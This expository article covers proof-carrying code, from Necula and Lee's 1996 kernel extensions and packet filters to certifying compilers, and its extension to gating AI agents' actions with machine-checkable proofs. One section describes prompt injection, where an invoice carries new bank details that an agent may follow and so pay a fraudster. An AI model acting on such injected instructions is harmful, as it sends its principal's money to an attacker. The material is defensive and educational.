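# Proof-Carrying Code and Proof-Carrying Actions: Requiring a Checkable Justification Before Software or an AI Agent Acts

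## Background: untrusted code, untrusted agents and machine-checked proofs

Proof-carrying code is a technique for running an untrusted program safely. The program comes with a formal proof that it obeys rules the recipient has set, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee introduced the idea in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for operating systems that let outsiders install code. Since 2025, researchers have tried the same approach with AI agents, allowing an action such as a payment or a file deletion only if it comes with a machine-checkable justification.

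Suppose a company has 100 euros in an account. In one case, a supplier offers it a small program that would run on the company's server and settle invoices automatically. In another, an AI agent that reads the company's mail proposes to pay an invoice for 30 euros. The server can examine the program or the request, but not whoever made it. The supplier may be hostile, or honest but careless. The agent may have misread the invoice, or a fraudster may have written the invoice to mislead it. The field calls the supplier and the agent producers, and the company, which bears the risk, the consumer.

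The familiar defences each cover part of this problem. A digital signature shows who sent a program and that nobody has altered it since, but the sender may be malicious or mistaken. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula's, cites the case of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package whose new maintainer added a flaw that took effect only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, limits what a program can reach, but it cannot establish that the program computes the right answer, and often it can only halt a program that misbehaves. Someone inspecting the source code must work out its behaviour from scratch, knowing less than its author did, and for most properties of interest no algorithm can decide for every program whether the property holds.

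A reference monitor observes a program as it runs and stops it when it is about to break a rule. *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, by Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, describes what such a monitor can enforce. The monitor observes only one execution, up to the present moment, so it can enforce rules whose every violation can be detected at a definite step. It can enforce "no payment larger than the balance", but not a ban on leaking information from one variable to another, because whether a leak has occurred depends partly on what the program would have done in other executions.

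Proof-carrying code shifts the work of showing that a program is safe from the consumer to the producer. The consumer publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what a program may do. The producer must supply a proof that the program complies, and a small program called the checker decides whether the proof establishes this, so the consumer does not need to know who the producer is.

### A withdrawal, worked through

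A safety policy needs a way to state what must be true before a step (a precondition) and after it (a postcondition). Suppose a program consists of the single instruction b := b − a, which subtracts a withdrawal a from a balance b. The company wants the balance to end at or above zero, so the postcondition is b ≥ 0. From a balance of 100, a withdrawal of 30 leaves 70, but a withdrawal of 130 leaves −30 and violates the postcondition.

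Replacing b with its new value, b − a, in the postcondition b ≥ 0 gives b − a ≥ 0, or b ≥ a. This is the weakest precondition, the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which the instruction is sure to make the postcondition true. A stricter condition, such as b ≥ a + 50, would also prevent an overdraft, but it would reject a safe withdrawal of 60 from a balance of 100, which would leave 40.

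For longer programs, the calculation starts at the last instruction and works backwards. Suppose a program makes two withdrawals of 60. The second is safe if b ≥ 60 when it starts. Substituting b − 60 for b gives the condition that must hold before the first withdrawal, b − 60 ≥ 60, or b ≥ 120. An account holding 100 fails this condition, although each withdrawal alone would pass a check against the opening balance. Necula and Lee's system computed its formulas the same way, working backwards through machine instructions.

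An invariant is a condition that holds at every moment. Suppose the program now checks the balance b before withdrawing an amount a: if b − a ≥ 0, then b := b − a. If the test succeeds, the new balance is b − a, which is non-negative, and if it fails, the balance doesn't change. So if b ≥ 0 before a withdrawal, it is still true afterwards, whatever the amount. For an account that opens at 100, b ≥ 0 is therefore an invariant, however many withdrawals follow. The program's verification condition expresses this reasoning as a logical formula, which is computed from the program and, if true, implies that the program is safe. Programs with loops need invariants because the component that generates the formulas would otherwise have to scan a loop's body an unbounded number of times. In Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*, the producer writes these invariants into the code.

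### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which applies a rule from a fixed list. For example, one rule allows the conclusion G if "F implies G" and "F" appear on earlier lines. To check this step, a program only has to confirm that both lines exist and that their parts match. Finding a proof is harder because it requires choosing among all the rules at every step, and often inventing an invariant that appears nowhere in the code being verified. No procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

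Writing a formal proof takes far more effort than checking one. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, also took about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). By contrast, one checker can check all of Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics with 2.5 million lines and more than 700 contributors, in about 100 seconds on eight threads (De Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

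AI has since made proofs easier to find. Anthropic's models wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It runs to 13 million lines, and checking a proof that long is not trivial. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, describes a first attempt to compile the files that ran out of memory and a later one that succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. A proof about a payment is tiny by comparison. For proof-carrying code, it matters more that producers can now generate proofs more easily, because Necula and Lee had named the automatic generation of proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

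### Kernels, soundness and the trusted computing base

The software behind these figures is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and have them checked. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. Most of Lean is for producing proofs, and this part includes tactics, which are small programs that search for steps. Lean's core, the kernel, checks the proofs. Lean represents a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a category of values, and a proof as a value of that type. The kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement.

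Every tactic must produce a complete proof for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, connects this with the de Bruijn criterion, under which a reader needs to trust only a relatively small checker, however complicated the search for the proof. The same reasoning applies to language models. Kleppmann argues that it does not matter if they "hallucinate nonsense", since the checker will reject an invalid proof and force the model to try again.

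Proof-carrying code and proof-carrying actions both depend on soundness, which means that the checker accepts proofs only of statements that follow from the axioms. Completeness means that every true statement has a proof the checker will accept. Unsoundness is the more serious failure because it can let a dangerous program in, whereas incompleteness leads the checker to reject some safe programs. Some incompleteness is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of checkable proofs that is strong enough for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth.

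In July 2026, a soundness bug led Lean's kernel to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is an open problem about whether a simple rule for halving and tripling numbers always leads to 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to a missing check on one kind of type definition. Another programmer reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, including any claim of safety. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the short proof was reported. An independent checker called nanoda, which exists partly to catch such errors, had also accepted the disproof.

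In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) concluded that storing proofs for independent rechecking is a needless burden, and wrote that he knew of no case where a second checker had caught a soundness error the first had missed. De Moura replied, in effect, that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in nanoda. The nanoda bug was already gone a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. This one episode suggests that a second checker gives real but modest protection. Paulson's objection is also weaker for proof-carrying code than for mathematics done inside one program, because a consumer dealing with a stranger must receive something it can check for itself. By October, Lean shipped with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude models had written one of them under close human supervision, along with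 a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if set theory is.

Even that kernel depends on a compiler and a processor that might be faulty. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, and Schneider and colleagues state the classic principle that it should be as small and simple as possible. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. It recommends that the recipient write the statement in a separate file, build the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, and then use a tool to confirm that it proves that exact statement. The recipient must still trust that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the tool and the sandbox work, and that they wrote the right statement.

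### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model is a program that takes text and produces more text. An agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out actions. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as "read mail" or "pay". When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request like pay(supplier, 30), the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input.

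The user's instructions and the contents of an invoice therefore both reach the model as text. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions into material that the agent will read, such as a line in an invoice giving new bank details, which the model may follow. The resulting payment request is well formed and carries the company's own credentials, so a signature on it is no evidence of good intent. The problem is older than language models. Schneider and colleagues describe how the Melissa and Love Bug viruses hid a script in an email. The mail program ran the script with all the privileges of the person who opened the email, so the operating system had no reason to block it.

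A producer can prove a program safe once, before it runs. An agent's next action does not exist until the model produces it, and nobody can yet derive from a model's internal numbers a proof that all its future actions will comply, so each action needs its own proof. A gate between the agent and its tools runs a call only if it accepts the accompanying certificate. A certificate is any object that a machine can check, such as a proof, a signed statement or a typed record of evidence. The statement that the agent must prove for an action is called its obligation. For the 30-euro invoice, the obligation is 100 − 30 ≥ 0. This arrangement works only under complete mediation, meaning that no action can reach the protected system except through the gate. It also brings back some of the limits of the reference monitor, because a proof about one action covers a sequence only if the obligation accounts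 for earlier actions.

### Three separate claims

Anyone who concludes that the payment is safe because the gate accepted it is making three claims, each of which can be false even if the other two are true.

*The proof is valid.* This is the claim that the checker settles, subject to the trusted computing base.

*The specification must match what its authors meant.* A specification is a formal description of what must hold, and the company's contains only b ≥ 0. It has no condition on who receives the money, so a payment of 30 euros to the fraudster satisfies it, with a valid proof. It also allows negative amounts, so a "withdrawal" of −50 raises the balance from 100 to 150. Experts make similar mistakes. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers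 include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A reader who knows Lean will spot that one at a glance, but larger statements are harder to check. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal classification of finite simple groups that rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. A specification can also contradict itself, and then every program has a valid proof of compliance. Appel and Felten (2001) therefore treat the consistency of a security policy as something to establish separately.

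Researchers disagree about how much of this work a machine can take over. Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language and thinks the risk of losing subtleties is manageable. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. Their result concerns arbitrary texts, whereas a payment policy may be only a few lines long, which makes human review feasible. But a short policy can still be inadequate, since b ≥ 0 doesn't stop the fraudster.

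*The formal model matches the world.* A proof is about a mathematical description of a program or tool, so it applies to the real one only if the description is accurate. If the description of the payment tool omits a fee of 3 euros, the gate will accept a payment of 98 from an account of 100, and the account will end at −1. The model's arithmetic can also differ from the program's. The tested withdrawal above is safe for ordinary integers, but many programs store a balance as an unsigned 64-bit number, which cannot be negative. In that format, 100 − 130 wraps round to 2⁶⁴ − 30, which passes the test and leaves the account with about 18 quintillion euros. Necula and Lee avoided this error by defining addition in their model modulo 2⁶⁴, as their processor performed it. They deliberately left out the processor's cache and timing, so a proof in their system cannot rule out a program that leaks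 a secret through its running time.

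## 1996 to 1998: how Necula and Lee made programs carry safety proofs

The kernel of an operating system controls the computer's memory and devices, so faulty code inside it can corrupt anything else on the machine. Application programmers still want to put code there because it avoids the delay of switching between the application and the kernel. In the mid-1990s, a kernel could interpret such code one instruction at a time, insert checks around its memory accesses, or accept only programs written in a safe language and compiled by a trusted compiler. Interpretation and inserted checks slowed every run, and a safe language excluded hand-tuned machine code. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the kernel to accept machine code from anyone and run it at full speed. They presented their solution at a 1996 symposium, where it won the best-paper award.

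### Three stages and a three-part policy

In a second paper, in 1997, Necula divided the life of a proof-carrying program into certification, validation and execution. During certification, the producer compiles the program and constructs a proof that it obeys the safety policy. During validation, the consumer checks that proof. The consumer can then execute the program any number of times without further checks. Certification may need expensive tools or a person's help, but the producer does it only once.

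The consumer's designer must first write the safety policy. Necula and Lee's policy had three parts. The verification-condition generator is a program that reads machine code and computes the formula that needs a proof. The axioms are the rules of logic and arithmetic that the proof may use. The precondition describes the state that the consumer guarantees when the code starts, such as which register will hold which address. A policy can also include a postcondition, which could, for instance, require code to acquire a lock before it writes to a shared word and to release the lock before it returns.

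The producer runs the generator to find out what to prove. The consumer then runs it on the code it received to find out what the proof must establish.

### A processor that gets stuck

To define "safe" exactly, Necula and Lee described an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor of the time. The imaginary machine has eleven registers, r0 to r10, and a memory M, in which M[a] is the eight-byte word at address a. The symbols ⊕ and ⊖ stand for addition and subtraction modulo 2⁶⁴.

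Unlike the real processor, the imaginary one checks each memory access against the policy. It loads a word from address a only if the policy makes a readable, and stores a word there only if the policy makes a writable. If a check fails, no rule describes what the processor does next, and it is stuck. A program is safe if it can never get stuck.

The table gives the rules for five instructions. The generator works backwards from the end of the program, so N in the last column stands for the condition it has already computed for the next instruction.

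| Instruction | Effect on the imaginary processor | Condition that must hold before it |
|---|---|---|
| ADDQ s, n, d | d becomes s ⊕ n | N, with s ⊕ n in place of d |
| LDQ d, n(s) | d becomes M[s ⊕ n] if that address is readable; otherwise stuck | readable(s ⊕ n), and N with M[s ⊕ n] in place of d |
| STQ s, n(d) | the word at d ⊕ n becomes s if that address is writable; otherwise stuck | writable(d ⊕ n), and N with the updated memory in place of M |
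| BEQ s, L | jumps to L if s = 0; otherwise continues | if s = 0, the condition at L; if s ≠ 0, N |
| RET | stops | the postcondition |

The substitutions work as they did for the bank withdrawal. Only loads and stores add a new requirement. The BEQ rule attaches the outcome of a test to the code that follows, so a program's own tests can help justify what it does next.

### Seven instructions, worked backwards

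Necula and Lee's main example is a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each running process. Each entry has two words, a tag and a data word, and the process may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel lets each process install code to work on its own entry, and calls that code with the entry's address in r0.

In words, the policy forbids the code to touch other entries, to change the tag, to change the data word when the tag is zero, or to modify registers that the kernel relies on. The last of these rules takes care of itself, because the instructions can name only the eleven registers that the code is free to use. The precondition covers the rest:

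- r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0, meaning that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value;
- readable(r0) and readable(r0 ⊕ 8), the addresses of the tag and the data word;
- M[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8), where ⇒ means "implies".

The precondition contains no explicit prohibitions. It includes no statement that another entry is readable or that the tag is writable, so a program that reads another entry or writes to the tag would need a proof of something that does not follow from the precondition.

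The program adds 1 to the data word if it may:

```
1   ADDQ r0, 8, r1     r1 := address of the data word
2   LDQ  r0, 8(r0)     r0 := the data word
3   LDQ  r2, -8(r1)    r2 := the tag
4   ADDQ r0, 1, r0     r0 := r0 + 1
5   BEQ  r2, L1        go to L1 when the tag is 0
6   STQ  r0, 0(r1)     the data word := r0
L1  RET
```

Suppose the tag is at address 1000 and the data word, at 1008, contains 41. Instruction 1 puts 1008 in r1, instruction 2 loads 41 into r0, and instruction 3 loads the tag from 1008 − 8. Instruction 4 increments 41 to 42, which instruction 6 stores at 1008 unless the tag is zero. Necula and Lee deliberately made the code awkward by loading and incrementing the data word before checking whether the result is needed, which suits the Alpha's timing, and by overwriting r0, the register that the precondition refers to. They wanted to show that such optimisations do not prevent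 a proof.

The postcondition here is "true" because the kernel requires nothing of the final state. Starting from there, the rules give the following conditions, where ∧ means "and".

| Before instruction | Condition |
|---|---|
| RET | true |
| 6 | writable(r1) |
| 5 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 4 | unchanged, because r0 does not occur in it |
| 3 | readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (M[r1 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
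| 2 | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (M[r1 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 1 | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (M[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8)) |

The program's verification condition, which Necula and Lee call its safety predicate, is the statement that for every value of r0 and every memory M, the precondition implies the last row.

The proof first uses an arithmetic axiom to show that r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0. The axiom applies only if r0 is a valid 64-bit value, which the precondition guarantees. The condition is needed because the operations wrap around at 2⁶⁴. If r0 could be 2⁶⁴ + 5, adding and then subtracting 8 would give 5. With this equation, both claims about readable addresses follow directly from the precondition.

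Proving the claim about the store takes three more steps. Assume that M[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0. By the equation, the tag M[r0] is also nonzero. The precondition contains M[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8), so we can derive writable(r0 ⊕ 8) by the rule that "F implies G" and F together give G. The assumption therefore implies that the data word is writable, which is the last part of the formula.

Without instruction 5, the program would store the data word regardless of the tag's value. The generator would then produce writable(r0 ⊕ 8) with no condition attached. The precondition does not imply this predicate when the tag is zero, so the producer could not prove it from sound axioms.

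### What the safety theorem guarantees

A proof of the safety predicate is useful only if the predicate implies safety. Necula and Lee's safety theorem establishes this for every program. If a program's safety predicate can be proved from the policy's axioms, and the imaginary processor starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then the processor never gets stuck. Every state it reaches is either one from which it can take another step or a final state, at a RET instruction, in which the postcondition holds.

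Necula's 1997 paper gives the full argument, which goes one instruction at a time. If an instruction's condition holds when the processor reaches it, the processor can execute it, and the next instruction's condition will hold afterwards. For example, the condition for a load has two parts. The first is that the address is readable, so the test succeeds. The second is the next instruction's condition with the loaded value already substituted, so that condition is true after the load. The precondition makes the first instruction's condition true, so by induction each later instruction's condition holds when the processor reaches it.

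A real Alpha performs none of these tests. If they would always succeed, though, the real processor behaves like the imaginary one, so the consumer can run the code without checks. The theorem still depends on the axioms being true and on the imaginary processor matching the real one. It also does not guarantee that the program finishes. The table program does, because all its jumps go forward, but a program that looped forever without an unsafe access would also satisfy the theorem.

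### Checking a proof by checking its type

The consumer needs proofs in a form that a small program can check. Necula and Lee chose the Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, a language for describing logics. Like Lean, it represents statements as types and proofs as values of those types.

In LF, the proofs of a statement P form a type, pf P. The consumer declares each rule of its logic as a typed constant. For example, the rule that derives "P and R" from P and R becomes a constant that takes values of types pf P and pf R and returns a value of type pf (P ∧ R). A proof of "P implies R" contains a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of R. In the table example, the assumption that the tag is not zero becomes the parameter of such a function. If a proof used the assumption elsewhere, it would refer to the parameter outside its function. The type checker would reject this, as a compiler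 rejects an undefined variable.

To validate a program, the consumer computes its safety predicate SP and checks that the supplied value has type pf SP. Necula showed that derivations in the logic correspond one-to-one with LF values in a standard form, so a value of the right type can exist only if the statement has a proof.

The type checker does not depend on the policy. Necula used the same one for both of his main experiments and changed only the list of constants. The 1996 version was about five pages of C, and Necula and Lee thought it simple enough that anyone who distrusted it could write their own. It checked the table program's proof in 1.4 milliseconds. The complete file was 340 bytes long, and the machine code took up the first 45. For the 1997 version, Necula restricted LF to a fragment with simpler rules, because checking full LF can take exponential time in the worst case.

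### Altered code and altered proofs

Tampering with the file is, in Necula's words, "either detected or harmless". Someone who intercepts the file can change the code, the proof or both. If they change only the code, its safety predicate will very likely change too, and the old proof will no longer match. If they change only the proof, it will usually fail the type check or prove some other statement. If they change both so that the new proof is valid for the new code, then the new code is also safe.

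"Harmless" here means only that the code still obeys the safety policy. In the table program, someone could change instruction 4 so that it adds 2 to the data word. The register r0 does not occur in the condition that follows, so the safety predicate stays the same and the original proof remains valid. The kernel would accept the altered program, which would turn 41 into 43. A consumer still needs a digital signature to check that the code arrived as its author sent it.

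### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which are small routines that an application installs in the kernel to examine each arriving network packet and select the ones meant for the application. These filters run so often that saving even a little time per packet adds up.

They copied their policy from the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), an established system that interprets filters written in a restricted language. A filter may read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, may write only to the scratch memory, and may jump only forward, so it always finishes. The precondition states that r1 holds the packet's address, r2 holds its length and r3 holds the address of the scratch memory. It also states that a packet has at least 64 bytes, the minimum on an Ethernet network, and that the packet and scratch memory do not overlap.

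The requirement that the packet and scratch memory not overlap matters for filters that write. Under the memory rules in Necula's textbook chapter, reading address c after storing v at address a gives v if c = a, and the old contents of c otherwise. If a filter stores a value in scratch memory and then reads a word of the packet, a proof without this requirement would have to allow for the filter having just overwritten that word.

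They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. ARP, in the table below, is the protocol that computers on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Validation time (ms) | Memory for validation (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
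| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

Filter 4 is a good test of the method because it computes an address from data in the packet. The port number's position depends on the length of the IP header, which is stored in the header. Necula and Lee reduced the calculation to a shift, a mask and an addition, giving positions from 16 to 76. But a packet may have only 64 bytes, so the filter must check that the position is within the packet before it loads the port number. Without that check, its safety predicate would have no proof. "Without run-time checking" therefore means that the consumer adds no checks of its own, though the program may still need some.

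Necula and Lee took the measurements in the paper's *Performance Comparisons* section on a DEC Alpha 3000/600 with a 175-megahertz processor and 64 megabytes of memory. They ran the filters outside a live kernel, on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at their university, and compared them with equivalent filters built in three other ways.

BPF's interpreter was about ten times slower. Much of this gap comes from interpreting code instead of running it directly. A kernel could narrow the gap by compiling BPF filters, but this would make the kernel more complex and add a delay when a filter is installed.

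Filters in the safe subset of Modula-3, a programming language with strict types, took about twice as long. Their compiler left in bounds checks that the proofs made unnecessary, because Modula-3's types cannot express that every packet has at least 64 bytes. That fact is part of the precondition used in the proofs. But the comparison was also between hand-written assembly language and a compiler's output, so not all of the difference is due to the proofs.

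The comparison with software fault isolation gives the best measure of how much run-time checks slow a program. Fault isolation inserts instructions that keep a program's memory accesses inside a permitted region. Necula and Lee added these instructions to the same hand-written filters, and the proof-carrying versions ran about 25 per cent faster than the fault-isolated ones. The figure may understate the advantage, since the fault-isolated filters had to meet a weaker policy that let them read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block around the packet, even past the packet's end.

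Necula and Lee also produced proofs for the fault-isolated filters, with a precondition that allowed reads anywhere in the block. The files were about as large as before and took about as long to validate. A consumer could therefore use the proof checker instead of a separate program to verify the inserted instructions. No such verifier existed at the time for code in which an optimiser had removed some of those instructions, because it would have had to repeat the optimiser's analysis.

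Validation delays the start, so a proof-carrying filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. Filter 4 took 1.71 milliseconds to validate, and it made up that time after 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The last figure implies a saving of about 61 nanoseconds per packet. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so breaking even took roughly 1, 11 and 28 seconds. A filter that runs for an hour saves many times the time spent validating it. An agent's payment request runs only once, so the harm its proof prevents has to justify the time spent on the proof.

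### Loops, and a function for an ML program

None of the four filters contains a loop, so none needed an invariant. In 1996 Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. They had to write its invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard version in their operating system's kernel, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to validate.

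In Necula's 1997 paper, the producer marks a point in every loop with an extra instruction, INV I, where I is the invariant. The processor never executes this instruction. When the generator, working backwards, reaches a jump to that point, it uses I as the condition there instead of going round the loop again. The program's verification condition then requires each invariant to imply the condition of the instruction after it. The precondition counts as an invariant at the start of the program.

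This divides a program with loops into pieces without any. One piece runs from the start of the program to the loop, and proving its formula shows that the invariant holds on arrival. Another runs once round the loop, and proving its formula shows that the invariant still holds at the end. Together these proofs cover any number of rounds, just as b ≥ 0 covered any number of withdrawals. The producer writes the invariants, but the consumer does not have to trust them. If an invariant is false, or too weak to show that some load in the loop is safe, the formula has no proof.

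Necula applied this to Standard ML (ML) programs that use functions written in other languages. ML's type system prevents a program from misusing memory, for example by treating a number as an address. That guarantee no longer holds once a programmer links in a function written in C or assembly language, which the ML compiler cannot check. Necula proposed that such a function come with a proof that it follows the compiler's conventions. He used a simplified form of the conventions of TIL, an ML compiler.

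His example program adds up a list in which each element is either an integer or a pair of integers. In memory, an empty list is the number 0, and any other list is the address of a two-word cell. The first word holds an element and the second holds the rest of the list. Each element is the address of two more words, which hold a value and a tag showing whether it is an integer or a pair. The safety policy includes these conventions as axioms. One is that if e is a list and e ≠ 0, then both words of the cell at e are readable, the first contains an element, and the second contains a list.

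The hand-written function keeps the remaining list in one register and the running total in another. Its invariant is that the first register contains a list and the second an integer. This holds at the start because the total is 0 and the precondition guarantees that the argument is a list. In each round, the function first tests whether the list is 0. If it is, the function returns the total, which is an integer, as the postcondition requires. If not, the axiom about lists implies that it is safe to load the element and the rest of the list. The function then tests the element's tag to determine how to treat the value, much as the tag in the kernel's table determined whether a process could write. An integer plus an integer is an integer, so the invariant holds again.

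According to Necula, validating this function takes much less time than a trusted compiler would need to produce equally safe code from ML source. But the postcondition states only that the result is an integer, not that it is the sum of the list, so a function that ignored its argument and returned 0 would also pass. Necula also left out overflow, which Standard ML treats as an error, so a function whose total wrapped round could still pass. The rules he presented cover only reading from memory. In the later textbook chapter, he handles writing by adding a statement that the memory as a whole respects the types, so a program may store a value only where a value of that type belongs.

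### Who finds the proofs?

Generating the proofs remained the main obstacle. Working without help, Necula and Lee's prover took 5 to 10 seconds to prove a packet filter safe, thousands of times as long as the checker took to verify the proof.

They described this prover as "admittedly a toy". It often got stuck on arithmetic, and a programmer then had to add the missing fact as an axiom, for example that a number greater than 0 is also greater than or equal to 0. The prover kept each new axiom, and by the time of the paper it could handle most practical packet filters without help. This is little evidence of how well it would handle other kinds of program, because the axioms had accumulated while Necula and Lee worked on packet filters.

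Adding axioms on demand is also risky, because a false axiom would let unsafe programs through. A proof that uses a new axiom is valid only for a consumer that has accepted the axiom into its policy. Mistakes are easy to make in machine arithmetic. For example, "r ⊕ 1 is greater than r" is false when r is the largest 64-bit number, because adding 1 wraps it round to 0. Necula admitted in 1997 that he had chosen the axioms "a bit haphazardly", and thought that widespread use would require all consumers to agree on one logic.

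For the ML experiment, Necula used Elf, a logic-programming language based on LF. Elf searches for a value of a given type. Under the ordinary rules of logic this search runs for ever, because to prove G, Elf can look for some F such that "F implies G", then for something that implies F, and so on. Necula therefore gave Elf more restrictive rules, which were enough for the simple form of his formulas, and had the results converted into ordinary proofs.

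Loops were harder, and Necula and Lee regarded finding loop invariants as the most important problem still to solve for general assembly-language programs. Simple rules sufficed for the list function, because the invariant only had to record the type of each register in use, but there were no such rules for other properties.

They also worried about the size of proofs. The BEQ rule can copy the condition for the rest of the program into both of its cases, so each test in a series can double the size of the formula. Twenty tests in a row could produce more than a million copies. This had not happened in any of their examples, perhaps because people rarely write such code by hand. Extra invariants help, even outside loops, because they divide the program into shorter pieces with separate proofs.

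When the producer could not prove a program safe, they could change the program. For example, adding a bounds check before an array access makes the access easy to prove safe, but gives up some of the speed the method was meant to preserve. Necula and Lee never had to do this for their filters. But Necula doubted that proving finished machine code safe would scale to programs of realistic size, and thought it more promising for the compiler to construct the proof as it translated the program.

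## 1998 to 2025: smaller checkers, automatic proofs and what reached ordinary computers

### A compiler that writes the proof

A compiler for a type-safe language has most of the information a safety proof needs. When it translates a[i], it has a record that a is an array, and if it leaves out the bounds check, it has established that i is in range. An ordinary compiler discards this information after generating the machine code. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler that keeps it. Touchstone translates a type-safe subset of C for the Alpha processor and annotates each function with a precondition and postcondition giving the types of its arguments and result. It also annotates each loop with an invariant giving the types of the registers in use and any numerical facts the compiler relied on.

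The compiler passes the type information down in two stages. For every source variable, the front end writes a statement such as "t has type int", where t is a temporary name. Once the compiler has chosen a register for the variable, it replaces t with that register's name.

In a function that adds up an array of integers, register a0 holds the array's address, a1 its length, t0 the index and v0 the running total. The source language requires tests that each index is neither negative nor too large, but the Touchstone compiler removed both. The loop runs only while t0 < a1, so the index is never too large. To rule out a negative index, the compiler examined every change that the loop makes to t0, found only increases, and concluded that t0 never falls below its starting value of 0. It therefore wrote the invariant "v0 is an integer and t0 ≥ 0".

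Besides the usual conditions on a loop invariant, the verification condition requires the address a0 + 4·t0 to be safe to read. The index t0 is multiplied by 4 because each integer takes up four bytes. Under the policy, if e is an array of length n and 0 ≤ i < n, then e + 4·i is safe to read. The invariant includes 0 ≤ t0 and the loop's test ensures t0 < a1, so the proof is short. If the compiler had left t0 ≥ 0 out of the invariant, the verification condition could not be proved.

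A separate prover searches for the proof. Its task is easier than that of the 1996 prover because it only has to match the arithmetic reasoning the compiler used to establish the same facts before removing the tests. The consumer doesn't have to trust the compiler or the prover. A mistake in the compiler normally leads to a formula that the prover cannot prove.

Necula and Lee tested Touchstone on eight programs, including three image filters, a sorting routine and a decompression algorithm. The compiled programs ran about 10 per cent faster on average than those from the GNU C compiler and about 12 per cent slower than those from the manufacturer's compiler, although neither of those compilers performed bounds checks. Proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the machine code. Compilation took 72 per cent of the total time and the search for proofs took 22 per cent. Generating the formulas and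 checking the proofs, the only steps a consumer must repeat, took about 3 per cent each.

The programmer still had to help sometimes. Touchstone analysed one function at a time, so it could not determine whether an index from outside the function was in range. Necula and Lee added one-line preconditions to three of the programs to supply the missing facts. In two others, the string search and the decompression routine, the indices came from the contents of a data structure, so the compiler had to leave in some bounds checks. The language also lacked floating-point numbers, function pointers and recursive data structures such as lists.

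Certification worked well for debugging the Touchstone compiler. It caught many errors as soon as they produced unsafe code, and Necula and Lee credited it with cutting the compiler's development to three person-months. They found only one error that it missed, which produced wrong but type-safe code.

Java was a more practical target, because people were already downloading Java programs from strangers. In *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) presented a compiler, later known as Special J, that their company Cedilla Systems was developing. It compiled ordinary Java class files into machine code for Intel's x86 processors and put the proof in an extra section of the output file that existing tools would ignore. Proofs added 10 to 40 per cent to the size of the code. The compiler handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic, but it could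 not yet handle threads or dynamic class loading, or remove bounds checks.

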